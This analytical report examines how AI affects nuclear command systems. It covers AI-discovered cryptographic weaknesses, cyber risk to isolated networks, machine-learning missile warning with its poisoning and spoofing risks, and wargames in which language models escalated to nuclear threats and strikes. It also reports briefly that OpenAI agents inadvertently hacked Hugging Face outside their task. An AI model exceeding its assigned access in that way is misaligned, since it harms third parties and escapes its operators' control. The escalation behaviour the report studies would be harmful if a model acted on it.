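Stealing files is the easiest effect to achieve, because the attacker only needs to find and copy them. Disrupting a physical system requires knowing how its machinery works and how its operators will respond. In November the NCSC told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure within two years and named China as probably the best equipped to carry one out, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). An attack timed to a nuclear crisis would require controlling what a power company's equipment does at a chosen moment, which is much harder than getting into the company's network.

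### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Cryptography can keep a message secret, and it can also prove who sent the message and that nobody has altered it. For a launch order, this proof, called authentication, matters more than secrecy.

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. Under US law, these networks include systems for the command and control of military forces, so the advice applies to NC3. The NSA said AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. It added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later.

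Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics of the algorithms, so fixing a particular program cannot remove them. The companies said that the new post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat. They brought forward the switch to those standards in their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

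British officials had meanwhile confirmed part of this. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, as saying the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use it and said it would remain "the domain of national security". This is less reassuring for nuclear command than for bank customers, because the most likely attackers of nuclear command are the intelligence services of other states.

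An urgent warning and a statement of "no immediate threat" can both be right, because cryptographic weaknesses vary in severity. The best publicly known general attack on a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, a common type, takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than any computer could perform. A shortcut that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would astonish mathematicians but still be impractical. A well-equipped laboratory could carry out one that took 2⁶⁰. Nobody outside a small group knows where the new findings fall on this scale, or whether further work will improve them.

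Outside experts have tried to guess which algorithms are involved. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several early reactions, none of which is official confirmation. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the official advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that an ordinary computer could carry out the attack. He thought RSA, an older method, might do as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using elliptic curves or RSA.

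On 30 November, Anthropic also published a theoretical attack, using a quantum computer, on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) links the NSA's warning to Anthropic's paper, but the NCSC and the joint statement treat the two as separate. Anthropic considered the attack no practical threat, although it was "somewhat less confident" in the standards over the long run. The new standards are therefore safer than those they replace, but they may eventually need replacing themselves. In July, Anthropic had also used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and to attack a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

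### What the findings mean for authenticating orders

Outside experts think the weak algorithms belong to public-key cryptography, which lets two parties communicate securely without first sharing a secret. The NSA has advised operators to list the public-key algorithms they use, which also suggests this. If the experts are right, the consequences depend on the kind of protection.

| Protection | What it relies on | Likely effect of a weak public-key algorithm |
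|---|---|---|
| Codes on a card or in a safe | Both ends already hold matching secrets | None directly |
| A radio link with a key delivered by hand | A shared key and a cipher such as AES | None directly |
| Agreeing on a key over a network | Public-key mathematics | An eavesdropper may read the traffic, including old recordings |
| Signed software updates and electronic logins | Public-key mathematics | An attacker may pass off false software or a false user as genuine |

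The president's card and the codes that launch crews check seem to belong in the first row. If they do, the new mathematics would not help an attacker forge a launch order, because there is no public key from which to work out the secret. But governments don't publish how much of NC3 relies on each kind of protection, and the codes may travel through equipment that uses several kinds.

Signed software is a more plausible weak point. Computers usually accept an update only if it carries a valid signature from the manufacturer. If an attacker could forge that signature, false software might pass as genuine and could interfere with how the computer checks codes, without breaking the codes themselves. The attacker would still have to get the update onto an isolated machine and past any tests its owners run.

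Old recordings are mainly useful to an adversary as intelligence. A launch order from last year's exercise is useless once its codes have expired, but messages about war plans, equipment or routine procedures could help an attacker for many years. Changing encryption algorithms now cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded.

Military equipment also lasts a long time. The NSA warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). A radio in a missile silo or a satellite may have its cryptography built into the hardware, in which case a routine update can't replace it as it can on a phone.

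The findings may affect other countries' nuclear systems too. Russia and China both have national signature standards based on elliptic curves, and if Valsorda's inference is correct, these may also be weak. The US government learned of the problem before its rivals did, which is the kind of secret advantage that Gartzke and Lindsay worry about. It gave up part of that advantage when it publicly urged a change of standards, because Russia and China can act on the same warning. They may also find the weaknesses themselves, since, as Anthropic and OpenAI point out, American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

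### Whether these skills carry over to nuclear command

An AI agent makes progress on a test range by trying something, reading the result and trying again. It can't do this from outside a network that has no outside connection. The attacker could put all the instructions into software that someone carries inside, as the makers of Stuxnet did, but could not then correct the software's mistakes remotely. Alternatively, the attacker could try to run a capable model inside the network, but it would need a lot of computing power and would be hard to hide.

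Models' training data also contains very little about custom-built launch-control computers from the 1970s. It includes enormous quantities of public code, manuals and discussions among programmers, but most of this material is about common software. The DARPA contest and the cyber ranges used familiar kinds of software, so we cannot infer from their results how much worse a model would do on a system unlike anything in its training data.

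A failed attempt has almost no consequences in a test, but a single failure against NC3 could expose the whole operation. Even 12 successes in 12 runs on a network without defenders are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A leader deciding whether to rely on such an attack would want much better odds. Some NC3 safeguards, such as the rule that two people must act together, do not depend on computers.

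These obstacles protect the core of the system better than they protect its surroundings. The companies that design and build NC3 equipment do much of their work on ordinary corporate networks, the kind of target that Zero Energy imitates. The Defense Science Board found that intruders had stolen design information from such contractors. An attacker with stolen manuals and source code would no longer face an undocumented system. It could build a replica and let an AI model practise on it, failing as many times as necessary.

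Maintenance also narrows the gap, because an attacker who has compromised a supplier can reach an isolated system through the updates and parts that technicians bring in. As new NC3 equipment includes more commercial software, more of its code will resemble the software on which models already do well.

Attackers can also harm NC3 without breaking into it. Command posts need electricity, and some of their messages travel over satellites or telephone lines that have other users. If AI makes attacks on these power and communications networks cheaper, states may carry out more of them, which would raise the chance of accidentally affecting nuclear command.

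AI agents can also act outside their assigned task. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. A state that used thousands of agents on military networks would have to expect some of them to enter systems they had not been assigned to enter.

How much AI helps an attacker depends on the resources the attacker already has. The few states in the Defense Science Board's top tiers already have experts, money and patience, so AI mainly saves them labour and lets them pursue more targets at once. A weaker state may gain new skills, but those alone would not give it the agents, stolen equipment or years of preparation that an attack on an isolated network may require.

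On present evidence, AI helps most with gathering intelligence about NC3, because much of the useful information is held by suppliers and on adjoining networks. It probably also helps attackers tamper with components, since the first step is often to break into a supplier. There is much less reason to think that AI has made it easy to deceive satellites and radars at the same time, or to insert a false launch order. AI may help attackers more than this assessment suggests, because secret government programmes may be ahead of anything publicly known, or less, because the public knows little about how closely governments monitor these networks.

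### Faster repair and its costs

Defenders can use the same tools and have some natural advantages. They have the source code and manuals, can test their own systems as often as they like, and don't have to hide. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation of such flaws.

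AI may favour defence in the long run, because attackers can no longer use the flaws that owners repair first. David Chismon of the NCSC nevertheless expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. A more basic difficulty is that an attacker needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and install it on every affected machine. So far, AI has sped up the first two steps most. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in an open letter that there was only a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

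Checking and installing repairs is especially slow in nuclear command. A warning centre cannot easily accept losing radar data for an hour after a bad update, as a company might accept losing its website. A change to launch software also has to preserve both halves of the always/never rule. Engineers may therefore leave a known flaw in place for months while they test the repair. If commercial software has the same flaw, attackers may meanwhile learn about it from the public patch.

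Rushing out a patch is also risky, because one that engineers have not fully tested can break the network it is meant to protect. If that happened in a nuclear command system, crews would at first see only that a link had failed, much as the crews in Wyoming did in 2010, and would need time to rule out an attack.

More frequent patching also makes an intruder's secret access less dependable. A cautious leader therefore has less reason to count on that access in peacetime, but an attacker who expects war has more reason to use it before the next update, which could remove it.

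## Machine learning in missile warning

Nuclear warning systems sometimes report attacks that aren't happening, even when nobody has tampered with them. The best-documented cases, from 1979, 1980 and 1983, happened long before machine learning was good enough to use in missile warning. They are still relevant because a trained model would take over some of the tasks that went wrong.

### From sensor to assessed attack

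In 1980, the Senate Armed Services Committee had two senators investigate a run of false alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), is one of the fullest public descriptions of the American warning chain. According to the report, satellites compared each heat source with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar, so operators faced the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms that Schelling had described.

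Radars then looked for the missiles themselves. The satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their data straight to four command posts: NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the results.

Officers assessed detections in up to three stages. In the first, a missile display conference, the command posts compared their data. The second, a threat assessment conference, brought in senior officers, who could order first steps to protect the forces. The third, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147, about two a week, on detections that might have threatened North America. Only four cases reached the second stage, including a falling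 rocket body and a Soviet training launch from submarines, and none reached the third.

The sequence of steps is much the same today, and according to Saltini and colleagues, two independent sensor systems must still agree before the American system raises an alert. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) describes a different process in Russia, where an automated warning goes to the leadership while the duty operator reports on a separate channel and can argue that the warning should go no further.

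A model could enter at several points:

| Step | What a model could do | What a mistake could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pick a launch out of noisy heat or radar data | A missed launch or a false first alarm |
| Classification | Tell missiles from other objects, and warheads from decoys | Officers count a harmless object as a missile |
| Fusion | Combine satellites, radars and intelligence into one assessment | One sensor's error spreads to the whole picture |
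| Path prediction | Estimate where a manoeuvring missile will land | Leaders misjudge the purpose of the attack |
| Predicting preparations | Find signs that an opponent is readying its missiles | An exercise looks like the start of a war |

Some of this work has begun. Hruby and Miller cite reports that NORAD was helping to develop a system called Pathfinder, which combines data from military, commercial and government sensors.

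### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. The same picture reached Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Software that simulated a Soviet attack was being used to test NORAD's computers, and the simulation somehow got onto the live display. NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the usual story, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion.

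Officers stopped the alarm by checking the sensors directly. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, described this to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, SAC and the Pentagon noticed things that didn't fit a real attack. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. In less than six minutes, officers concluded that the warning was false. Fairly calm relations with Moscow also helped, because they made staff sceptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

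Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. Brown wrote that nobody raised the forces' alert level, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary warnings and bomber crews manned their aircraft.

The alarms of 1980 had a different cause. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty component began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. On 3 June, SAC's display showed 2 missiles and then 200, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The Pentagon's display later showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed. Bomber crews started their engines, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. Engineers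 installed a software fix, but it did not detect the fault when it returned on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

NORAD's screens never showed the false numbers, because their data took another route. Hart and Goldwater found that officers elsewhere had three reasons for doubt: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, though NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. Afterwards, NORAD stopped using the attack format for line checks and added a screen that showed its staff what they were sending out. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, NORAD's data should be compared with the direct sensor feed before the bomber crews were alerted.

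In the early hours of 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new Oko warning satellites reported an American missile launch, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the warning as a false alarm, against his instructions, according to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. Petrov later said he did so mainly because there were so few missiles, and he expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the satellites and that the more reliable ground radars showed nothing.

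In a history of the Russian warning system, Podvig attributes the alarm to software that could not handle reflected sunlight. The satellites had gone on combat duty only the year before, after many spacecraft and software faults during development.

People often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, and they may be right, especially as Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier and tension was high. But the radars would have shown within minutes that no missiles were coming, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done before then.

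In all three cases the error arose in the processing between the sensors and the displays, where most of the proposed models would be used. The sensors worked in 1979 and 1980, and in 1983 the satellites detected real light that the software misclassified. People caught the errors because they could check information the fault had not affected, or because they had their own idea of what an attack would look like.

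Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had corrected the machines' errors. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argues, according to a summary by the National Security Archive, that the same false alarms could have turned out much worse during a crisis or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

### What one alarm is worth

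How much an alarm should change an officer's mind depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. The following short calculation illustrates this with hypothetical numbers, because the real ones are secret or unknown.

The odds of an attack are the chance that one is happening divided by the chance that it isn't. The detection rate is how often the system raises an alarm when there is an attack. The false-positive rate is how often it raises one when there is none. Then

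posterior odds = prior odds × (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate).

Suppose that on a calm day the chance of an attack is one in a million, and that a warning system has a detection rate of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.0001. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,900, to about 0.0099, which is a chance of about 1 per cent. The system's alarms are nearly always false, even though it is right 99.99 per cent of the time when there is no attack, because real attacks are so much rarer than false alarms.

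A second alarm from an independent sensor multiplies the odds of attack by 9,900 again, raising the chance to about 99 per cent. This is the case for dual phenomenology, but it requires the two sensors to make their mistakes independently. Suppose both rely on the same model, and that when the first raises a false alarm, the second does too about half the time instead of one time in 10,000. The second alarm then only doubles the odds, and the chance of attack is about 2 per cent.

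| Evidence | Calm day (prior of one in a million) | Crisis (prior of one in a thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% | 91% |
| Two alarms with independent errors | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Two alarms, 1% of errors shared | 49% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms, half of errors shared | 2% | 95% |

The third row is the most worrying for designers. Two sensors that share only one error in a hundred would look independent in most tests, yet on a calm day this overlap reduces confidence in a warning from both sensors from near certainty to about 50%.

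Sensors from different suppliers can still make the same errors. Engineers might train the satellite and radar models on the same simulated attacks. A fusion system might also use a satellite alarm to direct the radar to a patch of sky and accept weaker evidence there. This makes sense for finding a faint missile, but the radar result is then no longer independent of the satellite alarm.

The crisis column shows how much the result depends on the prior. On a calm day, a single alarm implies a 1 per cent chance of attack. In a crisis that has made an attack a thousand times more likely, the same alarm implies a 91 per cent chance. If leaders believe the risk has risen that much when it has not changed, they will put the chance of attack at 91 per cent when it is still 1 per cent. A model that predicts an opponent's preparations would in effect help to set this prior. If it misclassified an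 exercise as preparations for war, leaders would find a later false alarm from a satellite far more believable, although the satellite was no more reliable than before.

The absence of an alarm is also evidence. If one sensor raises an alarm in a crisis and an independent one with the same error rates detects nothing when it should be able to detect an attack, the chance of attack falls from 91 to about 9 per cent. Officers made roughly this check in 1979 and 1980, and it works only if they can see the second sensor's data in time.

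### Failures particular to machine learning

No large nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so a model has no real examples to learn from. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, concludes that any warning algorithm would have to train on simulated data, which raises the risk of a hidden flaw. The problem is smaller for a single launch, because states have recorded the heat of many test missiles and can model the rest from the physics of rocket combustion. Hruby and Miller point out that states have much less data on hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight, and on failures of the warning systems.

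A simulated attack reflects its designers' assumptions about how the enemy would fight. If they expect a massive first strike, a model trained on their simulations may give a low score to a real attack with five missiles. It may also give a high score to anything that resembles the simulations. The false attack of November 1979 was itself a simulation, and officers were not convinced by it because they looked at the sensors. A model trained on similar scenarios might well have given it a high score.

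Hruby and Miller use the term "brittle failure" for a model's errors on cases unlike its training data. The Soviet satellite software of 1983, which did not use machine learning, failed similarly when sunlight reached the sensor in a way the software could not handle. To correct such an error in a trained model, engineers usually have to add examples, retrain it, and check that it hasn't become worse at something else.

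A third failure is a misleading confidence score. Real attacks are so rare that developers would probably train a classifier on data containing far more of them, perhaps half attacks and half harmless events. With that mixture, the correct score for an alarm as strong as the one in the calculation is 99.99 per cent. On a calm day, the same alarm means a 1 per cent chance of attack. Engineers can correct the score if they know how common attacks are in real use, but for nuclear war they can only guess. An officer with a few minutes to decide may take the number on the screen at face value, and later research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for errors, gives little reason to expect otherwise.

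An opponent could also cause errors on purpose. Data poisoning means corrupting the examples from which a model learns, so that it later makes mistakes. Hruby and Miller warn that this is often hard to detect until the model makes a mistake. Spoofing means feeding false signals to a sensor or network that is already in use. One form uses adversarial inputs, which are altered to exploit a weakness in the model. In the standard demonstration, researchers change a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the model misclassifies it.

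Altering a picture file is much easier than altering what a satellite detects. An attacker outside the network would have to produce the right heat or radar echoes in the right place, and one inside it would face the same obstacles as any other intruder in NC3. Poisoning the training data may be more practical, because the data could come from contractors or shared collections of simulations. There appears to be no publicly known case of a missile-warning model being poisoned or spoofed.

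An attacker might want to hide a launch. Hruby and Miller also suggest that a third country could fake an incoming attack as a diversion. Even unsuccessful tampering can do harm if the victim discovers it, because officers may then doubt true warnings. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes poisoned data as a possible cause of both paralysis and inadvertent escalation. Brown similarly told Carter in 1980 that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one.

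### The claimed gains

Supporters expect machine learning to reduce false alarms, detect missiles earlier and give leaders more time. The claim about false alarms is the strongest, because classifiers are good at tasks like sorting launches from other events, and there are many events to sort. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile.

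If such a model cut the false-positive rate in the calculation by 90 per cent, a single alarm would mean a 9 per cent chance of attack on a calm day, up from 1 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance in a crisis, up from 91. But if both sensors relied on the better model and shared half their errors, two alarms on a calm day would mean only about a 16 per cent chance of attack, compared with 99 per cent for two of the older sensors with independent errors. A more accurate model can therefore make the whole system less reliable if both sensors depend on it.

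AI might also recognise faulty equipment from unusual patterns in its readings, as Agahi suggests. That could have helped in 1980, although NORAD's remedies for the faulty messages were much simpler.

Earlier detection matters most for hypersonic missiles, which ground radars detect later in flight than ballistic missiles. Tracking them throughout their flight would probably take many more satellites. Hruby and Miller cite an estimate that 24 satellites could keep any missile in view of at least two sensors through the middle part of its flight. People could not process that much data quickly enough, so some automation seems hard to avoid. A model can predict a missile's target more accurately the longer it tracks the flight, but waiting for a better prediction leaves leaders less time to respond. Russia might also see the satellites as part of a missile defense system and look for new ways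 to evade it.

The claim that machine learning would allow more time needs the most caution. In Blair's timetable, only about three minutes pass between the satellite's detection and the first assessment, so faster analysis at this stage can save at most about three minutes. Ground radars then have to wait for the missiles to rise above the horizon, which software can't speed up.

More time can be saved only if leaders are told of an attack before a second sensor has confirmed it. Hruby and Miller consider this for cases where satellites have already seen preparations at the launch site, with later data confirming or correcting the first report. By the figures above, the alarm leaders first hear on a calm day would then have a 1 per cent chance of being real, instead of 99 per cent. An early warning could still be useful if they spent the time collecting information and reaching their advisers,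 but it would be dangerous if they took it as a reason to launch sooner.

Militaries could also save time by reducing the role of people in the warning chain. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, argued in Congress that humans should be "on the loop" in missile detection, supervising the system, rather than "in the loop", where it has to wait for them, so that it could work at machine speed. Horowitz warns that militaries that trust a model completely may cut the number of watch officers or remove them altogether, leaving no one like Petrov to stop the next false alarm. This would again save three minutes at most, and it would remove the human check that worked in 1979 and 1980.

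### What tests could show

Horowitz thinks it is too early to judge empirically how AI affects nuclear stability, because militaries have barely begun to use AI in their nuclear systems. But much of the disagreement about missile warning is about things engineers could measure.

The simplest test would run a model alongside the existing system, without letting the model raise alerts, and compare their false alarms. To give engineers 95 per cent confidence that its false-positive rate is below one in 10,000, the model would have to process about 30,000 harmless events without a single false alarm. At the rate American command posts held conferences in 1979 and 1980, collecting that many events would take nearly 12 years. Modern sensors record more events, and archives of old data would help, but engineers would learn much less from a hundred similar flashes from the same gas flare than from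 a hundred different ones.

The detection rate is harder to measure, since tests would have to use practice launches and simulations. Engineers could have a second team, with different ideas about how an enemy would attack, build simulations that were not used in training. If the model did much worse on these, it would have learned the first team's assumptions rather than how to recognise an attack. Engineers could also leave one type of missile or one season out of the training data and check whether the model's confidence falls on the missing cases, because a model that stayed confident when it was wrong would be unsafe to rely on.

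Testers would need to check separately whether two sensors' models make the same errors. Natural false alarms are too rare to reveal a 1 per cent overlap, so testers would have to feed thousands of false detections into one sensor's data and count how often the other sensor's model confirmed them. If it almost never did, the claim that AI reduces false alarms would be much stronger. Testers would also have to try to poison and spoof the models without telling the defenders when.

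None of this would show whether officers make better decisions with the model than without it. Testing that would require crews to work through drills that mix realistic attacks with faults, under time pressure, some with the model and some without. Wehsener and colleagues ran a tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command in which players trusted human advice more than advice from machines. If warning crews did the same, they might ignore a model that had proved accurate in the laboratory.

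In 2021 Hruby and Miller judged that methods for testing military AI were still at a very early stage. They recommended publishing research on its safe use wherever security allows, which would let outsiders check some of the claims.

Test data can set off an alarm. After 1979 the Air Force installed a separate test facility for $16 million so that engineers could stop testing software on the live system, according to the GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). In March 1980, during trials of a radar that was not yet in service, the equipment registered a simulated target as real. NORAD convened a missile display conference about a minute later, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). Training and testing a warning model would require far more simulated attacks than those trials used, and engineers would have to keep all of them off the live displays.

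## AI advice to leaders in a nuclear crisis

A president who decides alone still depends on other people's preparation. In Blair's timetable, the head of Strategic Command has one minute to describe the threat and the options, and many analysts, planners and briefers shape that briefing. AI could take over part of their work without having any role in ordering a launch. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But he added that militaries already use such models for decision support, where they influence what human strategists discuss.

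### From raw reports to a short list

An intelligence agency might have 400 reports on a rival's missile brigades, of which 390 describe a routine exercise and ten suggest that crews have collected live warheads. A language model summarizing them on one page might drop the ten as unrepresentative or focus on them. Either choice would change what the leader believes, and the leader couldn't tell from the summary what had been left out. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) support government use of these models but list omissions and invented facts among their weaknesses.

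Intent is harder to estimate because no sensor measures it. A model could compare a rival's movements with its past behaviour and estimate a 70 per cent chance that the rival is bluffing. That figure might be based on a few old crises between other leaders, but on a briefing slide it would look as precise as a radar reading.

Planners may also work out twenty courses of action, of which the leader sees three or four. If an AI model picks those few, the selection depends on the criterion it uses to rank them. An early launch ranks high if the criterion is how many silo missiles survive, but low if it is the risk of starting a war by mistake. Whoever writes the criterion therefore makes part of the leader's decision, and a leader with seven minutes is unlikely to think of an option that isn't on the list.

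Militaries already use software like this in conventional war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which helps American forces find and identify targets. With it, 20 people in a US Army corps could match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days to reach them.

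### Forged messages from outside

False information can also reach leaders directly, by telephone, television or social media, before any intelligence officer has checked it. This happened before AI could produce convincing forgeries. During the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, a hoax caller posing as India's foreign minister got through to Pakistan's president and threatened war, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister responded to a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was also a nuclear state.

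Those hoaxes needed only a telephone and a website. AI now lets a forger copy a particular person's voice or face. In March 2022, hackers spread a fake video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told his soldiers to surrender. The fake was crude and Zelensky quickly rebutted it, but the technology has improved greatly since.

A forged video is more likely to make a leader expect an attack than to cause a launch directly, which is unlikely because missile crews act on codes rather than on video of a leader giving orders. Leaders who expect an attack find a false alarm far more believable, so a forgery could make a faulty warning more dangerous even if nobody tampers with the sensors.

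Forgeries can also mislead a model that prepares summaries. If the model collects fifty online posts that copy one forged document, it may treat them as fifty independent sources.

A leader could also make the opposite error and dismiss a real message as a fake. For example, a leader may need to phone a rival to explain that an explosion was an accident. If the rival suspects the voice is cloned, the call may not reassure them. A secure line can establish who is calling, but the rival still has to judge whether the caller is telling the truth.

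### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tried to find out what language models would advise by putting them in fictional crises. In an influential early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had each of five models play all eight nations in a simulated world for 14 days. Each day, the nations chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. They ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack.

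All five models escalated early on, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days. In the neutral scenario, the average escalation score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2, while GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.0 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm launched them in about 7 per cent of its actions, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

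*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reported on a longer and more elaborate game. The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional superpowers. Alpha had more and better nuclear weapons, and Beta had the larger army.

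Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an actual move, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They picked from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The models saw a description of each option but not its score.

Two rules had a large effect on the results. The side that escalated further generally gained territory in proportion to how much further it had gone, and a big enough lead won the game. Once a model had made a nuclear threat or gone further, there was also a 5 to 15 per cent chance per move that an accident would push its choice one to three steps higher, and only that model knew it was an accident.

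At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. By Payne's count, 95 per cent of the games (20 of 21) reached "tactical nuclear use", and 76 per cent reached a strategic threat, such as threatening to destroy cities. The 95 per cent is an upper limit on actual nuclear use, because it counts every choice at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of those higher steps are threats rather than attacks. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes the 95 per cent as threats.

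Each model filled 14 of the 42 places in the games. The table shows how often it reached each level or a higher one.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Limited nuclear strike | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers three cases of all-out war. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 never did, but accidents turned two of its lesser choices into all-out war. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* takes its title from this result and criticises the accident rule. Accidents in the game could only escalate the conflict, so the two GPT-5.2 cases depend heavily on a number that Payne chose.

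No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves.

Deadlines changed the models' behaviour sharply. Nine games were open-ended, with up to 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Under a deadline, its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent, while Claude's fell from 100 to 33 per cent. In one game GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes on turn 19, the last. It described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident turned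 them into all-out war.

The games also tested how well models can estimate an opponent's intent. Claude's predictions were close to the opponent's actual move 66 per cent of the time, the highest rate of the three models. But in one 12-turn game, Claude was winning when it treated GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. Leaders most need a forecast when an opponent's behaviour changes, but a forecast based on past behaviour is most likely to fail then.

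### What the games can show

Payne's deadline scenarios differed from the open-ended ones in content as well as timing. In one, he told the models that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction" and that success required nuclear action. In another, he told them that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The scoring also matters, because territory decided the winner and the rules did not penalize civilian deaths.

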